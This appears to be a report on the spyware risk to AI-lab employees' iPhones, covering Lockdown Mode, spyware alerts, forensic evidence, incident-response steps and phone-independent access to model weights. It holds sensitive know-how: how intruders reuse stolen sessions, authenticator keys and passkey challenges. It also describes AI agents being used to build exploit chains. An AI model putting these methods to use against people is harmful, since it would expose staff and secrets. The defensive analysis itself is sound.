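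AI can help both attackers and defenders. Apple can use it to find flaws before release, and each fix protects every phone that installs it. Attackers need only one working exploit chain and can keep it secret. They can also study each update to learn what it fixed, as iVerify did by hand to locate the Nickname flaw, and AI should make this faster. That alone probably puts a company that takes two weeks to install updates at more risk than it was in 2025.

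Attackers may not need a model from an American lab. *Calif MIE, Part I* describes an exercise in which an AI agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to turn two known macOS flaws into full control of a Mac with Apple's protections on. A spyware company could run an openly available model on its own computers, where no AI company would see what it was doing. However, the agent was given the flaws, so the exercise doesn't test whether it could find them itself.

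AI has probably shifted the balance towards attackers for now, mainly by making skilled teams faster, but there is little direct evidence of this from real attacks. Google's count of 90 exploited zero-days covers 2025, before Mythos Preview, and WinFuture reported no sign that anyone had used the flaws Calif found against users.

### The search for an infected phone in Lockdown Mode

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of spyware infecting a phone in Lockdown Mode or a phone with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). In March, Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. That statement covers only what Apple has detected, and only spyware that companies sell, so it would not cover an exploit chain that a government built for itself, as the Triangulation attackers may have done.

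On 3 November, Calif posted a video of an exploit running on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. The attacker sent a malicious PDF over AirDrop, and the user accepted it. The jailbreak remained after the phone updated to iOS 27.2. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) slightly overstates the result in its headline, because Lockdown Mode is mainly meant to block things that arrive without the user's agreement.

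MacTrast, an Apple news site, pointed out that such a video is easy to fake, since Calif could have installed the jailbreak before recording began. The team seems unlikely to have faked it, because it had performed a similar jailbreak live on stage, but it had published no technical details by 8 November. If the video is accurate, the most worrying part for an employer is that updating and restarting an infected phone would not clean it. The employer would have to erase the phone completely or, more safely, replace it.

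There is better evidence that Lockdown Mode works against real attacks. In 2023, Citizen Lab reported that some phones in Lockdown Mode had displayed warnings when customers of NSO, a leading spyware vendor, tried a zero-click exploit on them, and that it had not seen this exploit succeed against any phone in that mode. Later that year, Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode blocked another NSO zero-click exploit. That exploit worked on iOS 16.6, the newest version at the time, so updating a phone could not have stopped it.

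The Coruna exploit kit stops if it finds a phone in Lockdown Mode, possibly because its developers feared that a failed attempt would expose their exploits. Particle News' *researchers detail coruna a powerful iphone exploit kit* cites an iVerify estimate that criminals compromised about 42,000 devices with the kit. This caution protects most owners who use Lockdown Mode, because criminals can move on to another phone. It is less reassuring for an employee whom an intelligence service has targeted for what they know.

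The lack of known infections is stronger evidence of resistance the more phones investigators have checked and the more often they would recognise an infection. Suppose they examined 100 attacked phones in Lockdown Mode, and 5% of the attacks had succeeded. If they could recognise half of all infections, the chance of finding none would be 0.975<sup>100</sup>, or about 8%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 5%. If they could recognise only one infection in ten, the chance would be 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%, and finding none would be very weak evidence.

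Neither number is public for Lockdown Mode. Few people use it, and Kaspersky's investigation showed how easily an infection can go unnoticed. The lack of known infections suggests that Lockdown Mode defeats most commercial spyware, but it doesn't rule out a few successful attacks by a government that rarely uses its best exploits.

### Who can still get in

Every added protection makes an attack more expensive. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* puts the price of a reliable Chrome exploit that escapes the sandbox at $100,000 to $300,000. In 2019, the broker Zerodium was offering millions for a complete zero-click chain that survived a restart. On a phone with MIE and Lockdown Mode, attackers can use fewer flaws, and a failed attempt is more likely to leave evidence that leads to a fix, so they risk more money on each attack.

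Hardening a phone is enough to stop criminals with second-hand kits and the less skilled users of DarkSword. It probably also stops many governments that buy spyware, at least most of the time.

AI labs still have to worry about the attackers whom hardening does not stop. Even the $20 million that Operation Zero offered for a phone exploit is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A small team at Calif broke through the later defences of the newest iPhone, and intelligence services have larger teams and no reason to tell Apple what they find. At least one government very likely had a working exploit chain against fully updated iPhones for part of 2026, though it is much less certain that the chain would have worked on a phone in Lockdown Mode without the user tapping anything.

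A lab should still require recent phones, updates within a day or two, and Lockdown Mode for staff with sensitive access. It also has to count the phones that miss these requirements, because an attacker can choose which employee to target. At a lab with 2,000 employees, if 99% of phones are up to date, 20 are still vulnerable to an attacker with only an old exploit kit.

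## Threat notifications and mobile threat defence as early warning

Hardening cannot keep every attacker out of a lab's phones, so the lab needs to find out quickly when one gets in. An employee may receive a threat notification, a warning from Apple, Google or WhatsApp that someone probably targeted them with spyware. The lab can also run mobile threat defence products, which check its phones for signs of compromise. Kaspersky discovered Triangulation a third way, by spotting the attack in its own Wi-Fi traffic.

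### What the warnings disclose

Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, to people in more than 150 countries. They arrive by email and as a banner on the user's Apple Account page. Malwarebytes' *Apple now uses iPhone alerts for targets of mercenary spyware* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Apple also began showing them on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings.

Apple calls the warnings "high-confidence alerts" but accepts that its investigations can never be completely certain. It doesn't name the attacker or explain what triggered a warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection. This secrecy is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how often Apple is wrong and how many attacks it misses.

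Apple used to call these attacks "state-sponsored". iDrop News' *Apple Alerts Journalists and Activists to Mercenary Spyware Attacks* says Apple switched to "mercenary spyware" after the Indian government reportedly objected to the link with states. The new wording therefore doesn't indicate that governments are less involved.

Google and WhatsApp send warnings similar to Apple's. All three companies collect so much data about their users' devices and accounts that a warning is probably right, according to TechCrunch's *You've been targeted by government spyware. Now what?*. Each mostly sees attacks on its own products. Google has said that it sends its warnings in batches, rather than as soon as it detects an attack, so that attackers can't work out how it caught them. WhatsApp has sometimes disclosed more than Apple does. When it warned around 90 people in January 2025, it publicly named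 Paragon as the maker of the spyware.

### The rounds of August and October 2026

Apple sent warnings to people in 110 countries on 13 August 2026 and confirmed that figure to TechCrunch, according to *Apple warns iPhone users in 110 countries of spyware attacks* (Kantra, 2026). Another round began on 29 October. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) takes its figure from a screenshot of a notification that Costin Raiu, the former Kaspersky research head, posted on 30 October. Some journalists confused the two rounds. For example, TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026) covers the October round but uses the August figure in its headline and Raiu's 99 in the text.

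Apple has not disclosed how many people it notified, and the number of countries is a poor guide. Requests for help are a slightly better one. After the August round, the non-profit Access Now, which runs a helpline for activists and journalists, received 30% to 40% more requests than it usually does after a round, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by the Ghanaian Times as *‘Unprecedented’ number of Apple users received recent spyware alert, say investigators* (2026). Attacks may have increased, but the new Lock Screen alert is also harder to ignore.

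### Targeting and infection

A warning means that Apple believes someone attacked the phone, not that the attack succeeded. Several members of the German parliament received warnings in the October round. Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple warns German lawmakers their iPhones were targeted by spyware* that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, did not know whether anyone had broken into their phones but told them to assume it was possible. When Thai politicians received warnings, a minister stressed that a warning does not necessarily mean a compromised phone, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Meets With Thai Officials Over iPhone Spyware Alerts [Report]*. The minister was right, but a lab should follow the BSI's advice, because changing a few passwords unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving stolen ones in use.

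Raiu told Smalley about the October round of warnings, "So far we do not see any signs of compromise in the logs", but this is weak evidence that the attacks failed. He then specified signs "that could confirm which actor is responsible", so he may have meant only that the logs did not identify the attacker. He also made the remark within days of the warnings.

Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) reports that forensic checks confirmed many infections among people warned in earlier rounds, in countries including India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. Amnesty gives no overall proportion, and the people who ask for its help may be more likely than other recipients to have an infected phone.

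Some warnings have gone to people with no obvious connection to espionage. iVerify describes warnings to a limousine driver in Australia and to the children of a bus driver in Ottawa (Starks, 2026, *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone*). It takes them as a sign that spyware now reaches ordinary people. The warnings could also be false alarms, or the attackers may have wanted to reach somebody these people knew.

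The lack of a warning proves even less. iVerify says that Apple had sent no warning in about half of the infections iVerify found in an earlier set of scans. In 2026, none of the people whose phones it found infected through the Coruna or DarkSword exploit kits had received one. iVerify suggests that Apple may concentrate too much on governments and well-known spyware vendors. But Apple only offers to warn people who are targeted individually, which excludes the victims of criminals who infect anyone who opens a web page. An exploit chain that a government built for its own use might not trigger a warning either.

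### What a security app can see on an iPhone

A security program on a laptop can usually inspect other programs and their files, but a security app on an iPhone runs in a sandbox like any other app, so it cannot search the phone's memory for an implant. It has to rely on indirect evidence, some of which the owner may have to export by hand.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
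| Device settings | An old iOS version, a missing passcode, an unexpected configuration profile | Shows that a phone is vulnerable, not that anyone attacked it |
| Crash logs | Exploits that failed or crashed a process along the way | A clean exploit may leave none, and ordinary bugs cause crashes too |
| Diagnostic archive | Running processes, system logs and recent crashes | Covers a short period, because the phone overwrites old entries |
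| Backup | Traces in databases and attachment folders, sometimes years old | Omits working memory and contains private messages |
| Network traffic | Connections to known spyware servers | Encryption hides the content, and a new server is on nobody's list |

A sysdiagnose is a large diagnostic archive that an iPhone creates when its owner presses a combination of buttons. Apple intended it for finding ordinary faults, but it is often the best record of what the phone was doing in the preceding hours.

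Products differ in how much of this they collect. iVerify's free app checks a phone only when the owner runs a scan. iVerify's *DarkSword Executive Summary* says its business version continuously collects system data without user action. Shapira (2026), in *If Apple says your iPhone was targeted by mercenary spyware*, describes a tool sold by the device-management company Jamf that collects logs and crash reports remotely. These are the vendors' own descriptions of their products.

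The products then compare the data with known traces of spyware, such as process names and server addresses, and look for unusual behaviour. Access Now points out that an app that reports a phone as clean has only failed to find the known traces it checks for. It adds that leading spyware vendors test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. CERT-FR, the incident response team of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, refers in *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025) to an "absence of detection solutions" for the most sophisticated attacks.

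Mobile threat defence may detect criminal attacks that reuse a known exploit kit. In October 2026, iVerify reported that a bank employee's iPhone had become infected when the employee scrolled past a football advert on Instagram (Sabin, 2026, *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap*). *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes the exploit as a variant of DarkSword. Researchers had already published an analysis of that kit, so a detection product could look for its traces.

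### How common infections are

iVerify's figures for 2026 come from Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*. The published rates differ enormously, mainly because of who had their phone checked.

| Who checked | Result | Whose phones |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, by 2022 | Traces of Pegasus on hundreds of more than 1,000 devices | Mostly activists, journalists and others at risk |
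| iVerify, December 2024 | Pegasus on 2.5 per 1,000 devices | People who chose to scan, many of them prominent and already suspicious |
| iVerify, 2026, consumers | 1.07 infections of any kind per 1,000 scans | Users of its free checks, with four times as many ordinary people as before |
| iVerify, 2026, companies | 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans | Employees of its business customers |

Criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about three quarters of iVerify's detections in 2026, and mercenary spyware such as Pegasus accounted for the rest. If the same split holds for consumers, iVerify detected mercenary spyware about 0.27 times per 1,000 consumer scans, roughly a ninth of the 2024 rate. The people scanning their phones had changed so much that this drop does not show that such spyware has become rarer.

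iVerify credits the lower rate in companies to enforced updates and other security measures. Another possible reason is that companies check the phones of staff who suspect nothing, whereas a consumer has to decide to run a scan. The 2026 rates also count scans, not phones. Someone who scans a healthy phone every week adds 52 clean results a year, which lowers the rate without making anyone safer.

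CERT-FR describes a very different mix of attackers. By November 2025, ANSSI had handled several cases of spyware on the phones of senior officials and executives in strategic industries, but no cases of phones compromised for profit. But a national agency mostly hears about important people, and DarkSword attacks had only just begun by then. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Mobile statistics* reports about 2.7 million attacks in three months on users of its mobile products, but that count includes adware and other unwanted software, so it is not comparable with either of the other accounts.

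At iVerify's rate for companies, one scan of 2,000 phones would find one or two infections, most likely the work of criminals. A lab could act on that estimate, since stolen passwords are dangerous whoever has them. These rates don't show how likely it is that an intelligence service has infected an employee's phone with a previously unseen exploit chain, because the products would probably miss it.

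### False alarms, deleted logs and delay

Few phones are infected, so even an accurate product can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a lab scans 2,000 phones a week, and one of them is infected. The product recognises the infection in half of its scans, and wrongly flags one clean phone in 1,000. It will raise about two false alarms a week and one real alarm every two weeks, so only one alarm in five is real. If it wrongly flags only one clean phone in 10,000, about seven alarms in ten are real. A lab should ask the vendor for the product's false alarm rate before buying.

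iVerify and Apple still disagree about whether anyone attacked the phones in the Nickname crashes, which shows how hard it can be to determine whether a single alarm is real. False alarms could also inflate the published rates. A product that wrongly flagged one clean phone in 1,000 would report about one infection per 1,000 scans even if no phones were infected. False alarms probably don't explain most of iVerify's detections, because iVerify could identify the exploit kits behind them.

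Attackers also delete evidence. The Triangulation implant's operators removed crash logs soon after infecting a phone, and iVerify says that criminals in 2026 erased their traces before defenders could respond. A product that copies logs off the phone as they appear may save some of them. An attacker who controls the kernel can alter the data the product collects from then on, but can't delete a copy already on another computer.

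Stored copies can also reveal past infections once researchers publish new signs of an attack. Nobody knew before 2023 that a record of the BackupAgent process was a sign of Triangulation. A lab that had kept its logs could have searched them as soon as Kaspersky published this, and found infections from years earlier. Continuous collection may therefore be worth paying for even if the product detects nothing on the day of the attack.

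Warnings from Apple can also arrive late. The August and October rounds of 2026 were 77 days apart. If Apple sent no warnings in between, someone attacked the day after the August round would have waited nearly eleven weeks. Triangulation took over a phone within about three minutes, so a warning can limit further damage but will rarely arrive in time to protect the data already on the phone.

### The vendor's access to staff phones

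Access Now warns that anyone who lets a security app examine their phone gives the company behind it a detailed picture of their life. iVerify says it collects no personal data, and its business product works without the employer managing the phone. This is much less intrusive than requiring full backups, but even technical logs can show which apps someone uses, when they are active and which version of iOS they have.

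An intelligence service that broke into the vendor could use such data to choose a target by learning which employees of a lab had outdated phones and which phones nobody monitored. It might also see that its own failed exploit had left a crash log, and stop before anyone investigated.

A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the data on its own servers, which iVerify offers as an option, and by deleting anything investigators no longer need. Deletion conflicts with storing logs for later searches, so the lab has to decide how long to keep them. Keeping crash logs and process names for a year seems a reasonable compromise, with full backups made only after a warning. The lab should offer a separate work phone to employees who refuse to install the app on a personal one.

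### What to do when a warning arrives

Official advice on the first hour conflicts. CERT-FR tells people who receive a warning to avoid handling the phone and to call its experts. The BSI advises updating the phone at once, unless someone plans a forensic analysis. The best choice depends on whether anyone can collect the evidence within a few hours, and a lab can arrange that in advance. It could then proceed as follows:

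1. Agree on reporting before there is anything to report. Apple sends the warning to the phone's owner and not to the employer, and in most of ANSSI's cases the targeted phone was a personal one. Employees may stay silent if they think a report could cost them their job or let managers read their messages. The lab should promise in writing that neither will happen, and give them a contact they can reach without using the phone. The offer should also cover people who have just left, as the exploit developer had left Trenchant when Apple warned him.

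2. Verify the warning from another device. The owner signs in at account.apple.com, typing the address by hand, and looks for the banner at the top of the page. This takes minutes, so it comes before anything disruptive. Genuine notifications never ask the user to click a link, install anything or give a password. People can fall for a fake, but they can also dismiss a real warning. A Ukrainian soldier who received one in August thought it was a scam until he checked with Apple.

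3. Move discussion off the phone and away from it. This comes before collecting evidence because the phone has to stay on for that, and an implant may be recording. Someone should take it to an empty room. Kaspersky's investigators met with their phones in flight mode, but CERT-FR considers this inadequate, since spyware can record a conversation and send it once the phone reconnects. The usual mistake is to discuss the warning in a group chat that is also open on the suspect phone.

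4. Save diagnostics before anyone restarts, updates or erases the phone. A trained colleague creates a diagnostic archive, copies it to another computer and then makes an encrypted backup. Speed matters because the phone keeps overwriting old data, and a restart can destroy the best evidence. Turning on Lockdown Mode also restarts the phone, so it has to wait. The owner can easily ruin this step with good intentions, for example by switching the phone off, as the Trenchant developer did. If nobody can collect the evidence that day, updating at once is better than leaving a possible implant running. To restart the phone, the owner should switch it off completely and then on again, because some spyware can fake a reboot.

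5. Revoke sessions and credentials from a clean device. Session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in, may continue to work for a thief after the phone is gone. A lab should therefore end every session and remove the phone as a way to approve logins, as well as change the passwords. This comes after the diagnostics because an attacker who suddenly loses access may erase the evidence. The delay should be no more than a few hours, and accounts that can reach model weights should not wait at all. Waiting for the forensic results would be a serious mistake, because they may take weeks and prove nothing. Another would be to enter the new passwords on the old phone. If the risk seems high, the BSI also recommends a new phone, a new number and new PINs for Signal and WhatsApp.

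6. Check colleagues. An attacker interested in one employee may have attacked others on the same team, and each may think they are the only one with a warning. The lab should ask privately who else has received one, collect diagnostics from the closest colleagues and search its network logs for any suspicious addresses found so far. It needs the first phone's data to know what to look for. A message telling all staff to update immediately could destroy the evidence on every other infected phone. Checking only executives is also a mistake, since many of the infected employees iVerify found in 2026 were ordinary staff.

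7. Give the evidence to outside forensic experts. They come last because they need the data from the earlier steps, but the lab should call them on the first day and sign the contract long before. Access Now's helpline serves activists and journalists, so a company will need a commercial firm or a national agency. The experts won't know what triggered Apple's warning, and they may find nothing. Managers may then be tempted to return the phone to its owner and restore its access. The lab should replace it anyway, because a new phone costs very little compared with the secrets it protects.

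## What a compromised phone gives an intruder at an AI lab

Replacing an infected phone stops the eavesdropping, but the intruder keeps everything they have already copied. At an AI lab, they could be after model weights, research secrets that staff discuss, or material for deceiving and pressuring staff. A phone usually exposes the secrets and the personal material directly, but it exposes the weights only if other systems accept passwords, approvals or sessions from the phone.

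### What the phone does at work

The table assumes that the intruder fully controls the phone. Its last column covers the period after the lab has given the employee a clean phone.

| Role of the phone | What the intruder gains | What still works on a clean phone's watch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving login prompts | Approval of their own logins | Nothing, unless they copied the app's key |
| Receiving codes by text message | Each code as it arrives | Nothing |
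| Generating one-time codes | The key behind every code | The key, until the lab issues a new one |
| Storing passwords | Copies of them | Each password, until someone changes it |
| Storing synced passkeys | Possibly copies of the private keys | Each key, until someone removes it from the account |
| Storing passkeys fixed to the phone | Logins while they control the phone | Nothing |
| Staying logged in to email, chat and code review | Session tokens, and whatever the employee can read | Each token, until the session ends |
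| Recovering accounts | Reset links and codes | Any account they have already taken over |
| Sitting in meetings | Recordings | The recordings they already have |

Many logins require both a password and a confirmation from a phone, so a thief has to steal two things. If the employee also keeps a password manager on the phone, one infection can give an intruder both. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets login rules for US federal agencies. It lets the confirmation arrive on the device that is logging in only if that device doesn't leak information between the two channels, and an implant can break that condition.

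NIST also no longer accepts login prompts that the user only has to approve, because attackers sent so many that some users approved one. The user must now copy a code between the login screen and the phone. This helps against an intruder who has only the password, but one who also controls the phone could start a login on their own computer and copy the code themselves.

An intruder can use account recovery to get into accounts whose passwords were never on the phone. A typical reset sends a link by email and a code by text message, and an employee's phone often receives both. NIST calls the process of replacing a lost password or login device the weak point in many systems, partly because companies choose cheap backup methods.

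### What an intruder can copy

An intruder can copy a password or session token from the phone and use it on another computer. The intruder can also copy the secret key that an authenticator app combines with the time to calculate one-time codes. Each code works only once and expires within minutes, but the key stays the same for as long as the employee uses that app, so the intruder can calculate every later code without touching the phone again.

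Replacing an infected phone does not necessarily lock the intruder out. NIST allows an employee either to set up the app again and cancel the old one, or to export the key to the new phone. If the employee exports the key, the intruder's copy would still work.

A passkey has two parts, a private key on the user's device and a public key held by the service. To log in, the device signs a random challenge with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The device never sends the private key to the service, so a fake login page can't steal it. An implant on the phone is better placed to abuse the key because it runs on the device that holds it.

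According to Apple's *About the security of passkeys*, passkeys sync between a person's devices through iCloud Keychain, which encrypts them in transit. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* points out that any key that can sync can also be exported, and therefore doesn't qualify for its highest assurance level. An implant might therefore be able to steal synced passkeys. Kaspersky found that Triangulation's modules copied the keychain, but it does not mention passkeys, which Apple introduced only in iOS 16. Stolen passkeys are also tedious to cancel, because each one has to be revoked separately at the service it belongs to.

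An intruder cannot simply copy a key held in the Secure Enclave, a part of the phone that Apple isolates from the main processor. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* explains that an app has to copy an ordinary keychain key briefly into memory in readable form to use it. With a Secure Enclave key, the app sends the data to be signed to the Enclave and receives only the signature.

An intruder who controls the phone may still be able to use such a key. They would start a login on their own computer, forward the challenge to the phone, and send back the signature. If the key also requires the owner's face or fingerprint, the intruder could wait until the owner logs in to something and substitute the challenge from the intruder's login. NIST lists this kind of substitution among the threats from malicious code.

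This access ends when the intruder loses control of the phone, but one login may be enough to make it permanent. Some services let a logged-in user add another passkey, so the intruder could register one on their own device. After an infection, the lab should check for newly added credentials as well as cancel the old ones.

### Research secrets and the OpenAI forum

An intruder who controls an employee's phone can get research secrets without logging in to anything else if the employee reads them on the phone or discusses them near it. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a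 New York Times report.

The account comes from two anonymous people familiar with the breach. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it, though the company did not dispute it in its comments in the original report. ITPro also wrote that no algorithms were believed to have been exposed. That is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details, and the original report says only that the hacker did not reach the systems themselves.

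OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They did not consider it a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. This reasoning was weak, because a private individual can sell what they steal, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries.

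How the hacker got in is not public, and nothing suggests a phone was involved. But an intruder on the phone of an employee logged in to the forum could have read the same discussions.

Such discussions can be valuable even when they contain no code. Suppose a lab tests 20 ways to fix a training problem, at $5 million each, and only one works. A rival testing the same 20 in random order would try an average of 9.5 failures first, at a cost of $47.5 million. A chat message or a remark in a meeting identifying the fix that worked could save the rival that money, though the rival might not trust or understand it out of context. Knowledge of what works can also carry over to the next model, while stolen weights gradually become outdated.

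An intruder would learn more from a code-review session than from chat, because the session shows the code itself. Few people write software on a phone, but if a lab lets staff read and approve changes there, an intruder who compromises the phone can see some of the lab's source code.

### Material for deceiving or pressuring staff

An intruder can learn from a phone who an employee trusts, how they write and what they are working on. The attackers who sent phishing emails to OpenAI in 2024 had to pose as a ChatGPT user with a problem. With a session stolen from an employee's phone, they could have used that employee's real account to reply to a colleague in an existing conversation.

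An intruder can also record the employee through the phone's microphone and, with enough speech, use AI to imitate their voice in a call asking the lab's help desk for a password reset. NIST forbids voice comparison as a biometric check, but a help desk worker who recognises a colleague's voice may trust the caller without a formal check.

Private messages can also help an intelligence service choose an employee to blackmail or recruit. NIST writes that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" to stop users who collude with attackers.

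This material remains useful for years, and the lab cannot revoke it as it would a password. It also makes the phones of people without technical access worth attacking. An executive's assistant may have no access to the model weights but may know who does, and which of those people are thinking of leaving.

### From the phone to the weights

A lab's model weights are almost certainly not on anyone's phone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Uploading it at 50 megabits a second would take nearly two days. A working year of chat messages, at 500 a day and 100 characters each, takes up only about 12.5 megabytes. An intruder who wanted the weights would use the phone to get access to the lab's servers, then copy the weights from them by another route.

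Stealing the weights then depends on several conditions. The phone's owner must have permission to read the weights, or to change something that can read them. The lab's systems must accept a login from the intruder's computer, or the intruder must take over a computer that they do accept. The copying must also finish before anyone stops it. Controls at any of these points can prevent the theft.

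An intruder might also reach the weights indirectly. An intruder who can approve code changes might get a malicious program to run where the weights are stored, if nobody else has to check the change. Source code can also contain passwords and keys for other systems.

Published accounts of Triangulation and the Trenchant developer's case do not describe any theft of source code or model weights through a phone, though Kaspersky has not said what its attackers took. Such a theft could also be hard to trace to a phone, because the lab's records would show an employee's valid login and the implant might have disappeared when the phone restarted.

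In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Models have improved much since then, and one of Anthropic's models helped Calif write an exploit for Apple's hardware. A thief with the weights of such a model could run it without the monitoring its developer applies to customers.

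### How a home computer led to LastPass's backups

In the 2022 breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, attackers got from an employee's personal device to backups containing the company's most sensitive data. The breach involved computers, not phones, and has not been shown to be the work of a government. The fullest official account is *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company about £1.2 million.

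The backups were in Amazon's cloud, and the attackers needed an access key and an encryption key to read them. LastPass had encrypted the encryption key, so they also needed a third key to decrypt it.

The intruder first took over a LastPass software developer's company laptop, in August 2022. After the developer logged in with a second factor, the intruder used that login to enter the development systems and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. One contained the encryption key, in encrypted form, and some contained unencrypted passwords. The intruder also reached internal forums that described how the development systems worked. LastPass never found out how the laptop was compromised, partly because a scheduled system upgrade coincided with the attack.

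Only four senior engineers had the key to unlock it in their password vaults. On 12 August, the day after the first alarm, someone broke into the home computer of one of them through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films. A summary from ICO (2025) calls the computer a laptop, but the more detailed penalty notice calls it a desktop.

The attackers installed a keylogger that captured the engineer's master password to the vault. LastPass also required a one-time code, but the attackers bypassed it with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work one, as was common at the company, so the same master password opened both.

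LastPass responded to the first intrusion by replacing the Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. This did not keep the attackers out, because on 20 August they exported the contents of the engineer's work vault, which presumably included the new keys. They could then unlock the encryption key and copy the backups, which they did by 22 September.

The backups contained details of about 1.6 million British users, including their email addresses, and the encrypted password vaults of 1.2 million of them. The ICO saw no evidence that the attackers had decrypted those vaults. Amazon's systems raised an alert about odd activity on 15 October, but the LastPass security team did not hear of it for 18 days because of confusion over who should handle it.

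The ICO could not confirm that the same people carried out both intrusions. If they were different groups, they must have cooperated or traded, because the second group needed the key taken in the first intrusion to get to the backups. LastPass said the attackers targeted one of the four engineers because of the security around its own data centres, according to Computer Weekly. The attackers could have learned from the stolen documents where to look, though the notice does not say how they identified the engineer.

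LastPass allowed remote access to its internal network only from company laptops, through a VPN and with a second factor. The attackers could avoid these controls because the vault opened in a browser on a personal computer. The ICO concluded that restricting such vaults to company devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not eliminated it, because the first intrusion had started on a company laptop. LastPass did not finish issuing company-owned mobile devices to all staff until the end of 2024, more than two years after the breach.

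An implant on the engineer's phone might have worked just as well for the attackers. LastPass decrypts a vault on the device that opens it, including in its mobile app, so the keys would have been readable on the phone if the engineer had opened the work vault there. An AI lab would be exposed in the same way if an employee could open a vault on a phone and the vault held keys that give access to the weight storage from any computer.

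## Designing access so that a compromised phone does not expose model weights

A lab may never learn that an intelligence service controls an employee's phone. It should therefore design access to its model weights so that an intruder who controls any one phone cannot use it to copy the weights or change a program that can read them.

A lab can keep a compromised phone from exposing model weights without detecting the infection or relying on the phone to resist it. The hard part is finding every place where the lab's systems trust a phone, including the backup methods that staff use only when locked out.

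### What the security levels ask of phones

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposes five security levels, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. It defines each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists measures that would roughly achieve it. Each level also requires all the measures from the levels below.

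| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of phones |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Text messages and authenticator apps are acceptable for logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Access to the weights needs a hardware security key or similar |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Personal phones stay off the lab's network or follow its security policy |
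| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | No phones near the weights, and only limited exceptions near the rest of the network |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The SL4 ban, and no way to recover a lost key to the weights |

RAND cites Triangulation as evidence that even companies that take security very seriously have such vulnerabilities. Stopping a similar attack on a lab would probably require security level 4 (SL4), which covers operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the few operations a state cares about most, and stealing a frontier model could well be one of them.

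The upper levels are based on informed judgement, and the experts disagreed about them. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They agreed much more about SL1 and SL2, so there is little dispute that phone codes are too weak to protect access to weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft from March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It bans wireless devices from the rooms where staff can reach protected information, but its section on identification covers only AI chips and doesn't specify how staff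 should log in. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and assumes that labs will also adopt existing government controls, so this omission doesn't imply approval of phones.

The draft thanks security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions but adds that they do not necessarily endorse it, so it commits neither company. Separately, Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. None of the examples it gave is specific to phones.

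Those controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not ones that use novel attack chains. A zero-click attack on a chosen employee would probably fall outside that commitment, although the same controls would still hinder the attacker.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies can build SL5 facilities with proven technology, but only for running models that are already trained. Training and research are harder to protect because staff need more flexible access to the weights. Official guidance is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, was published as a first draft in July,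 and the agenda for a 2026 NIST workshop lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

### Logging in without a phone

A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a computer and holds a private key that it never releases. When the employee touches it to log in, it signs a challenge from the lab's server. The phone isn't involved, so an implant on it has no code to read and no prompt to approve. Security keys also help against attackers who don't control a phone. RAND describes how an intruder got into Uber in 2022 by tricking an employee and getting past an authentication app. A security key would not have signed a challenge passed on by a fake login page, because it checks which site sent the request.

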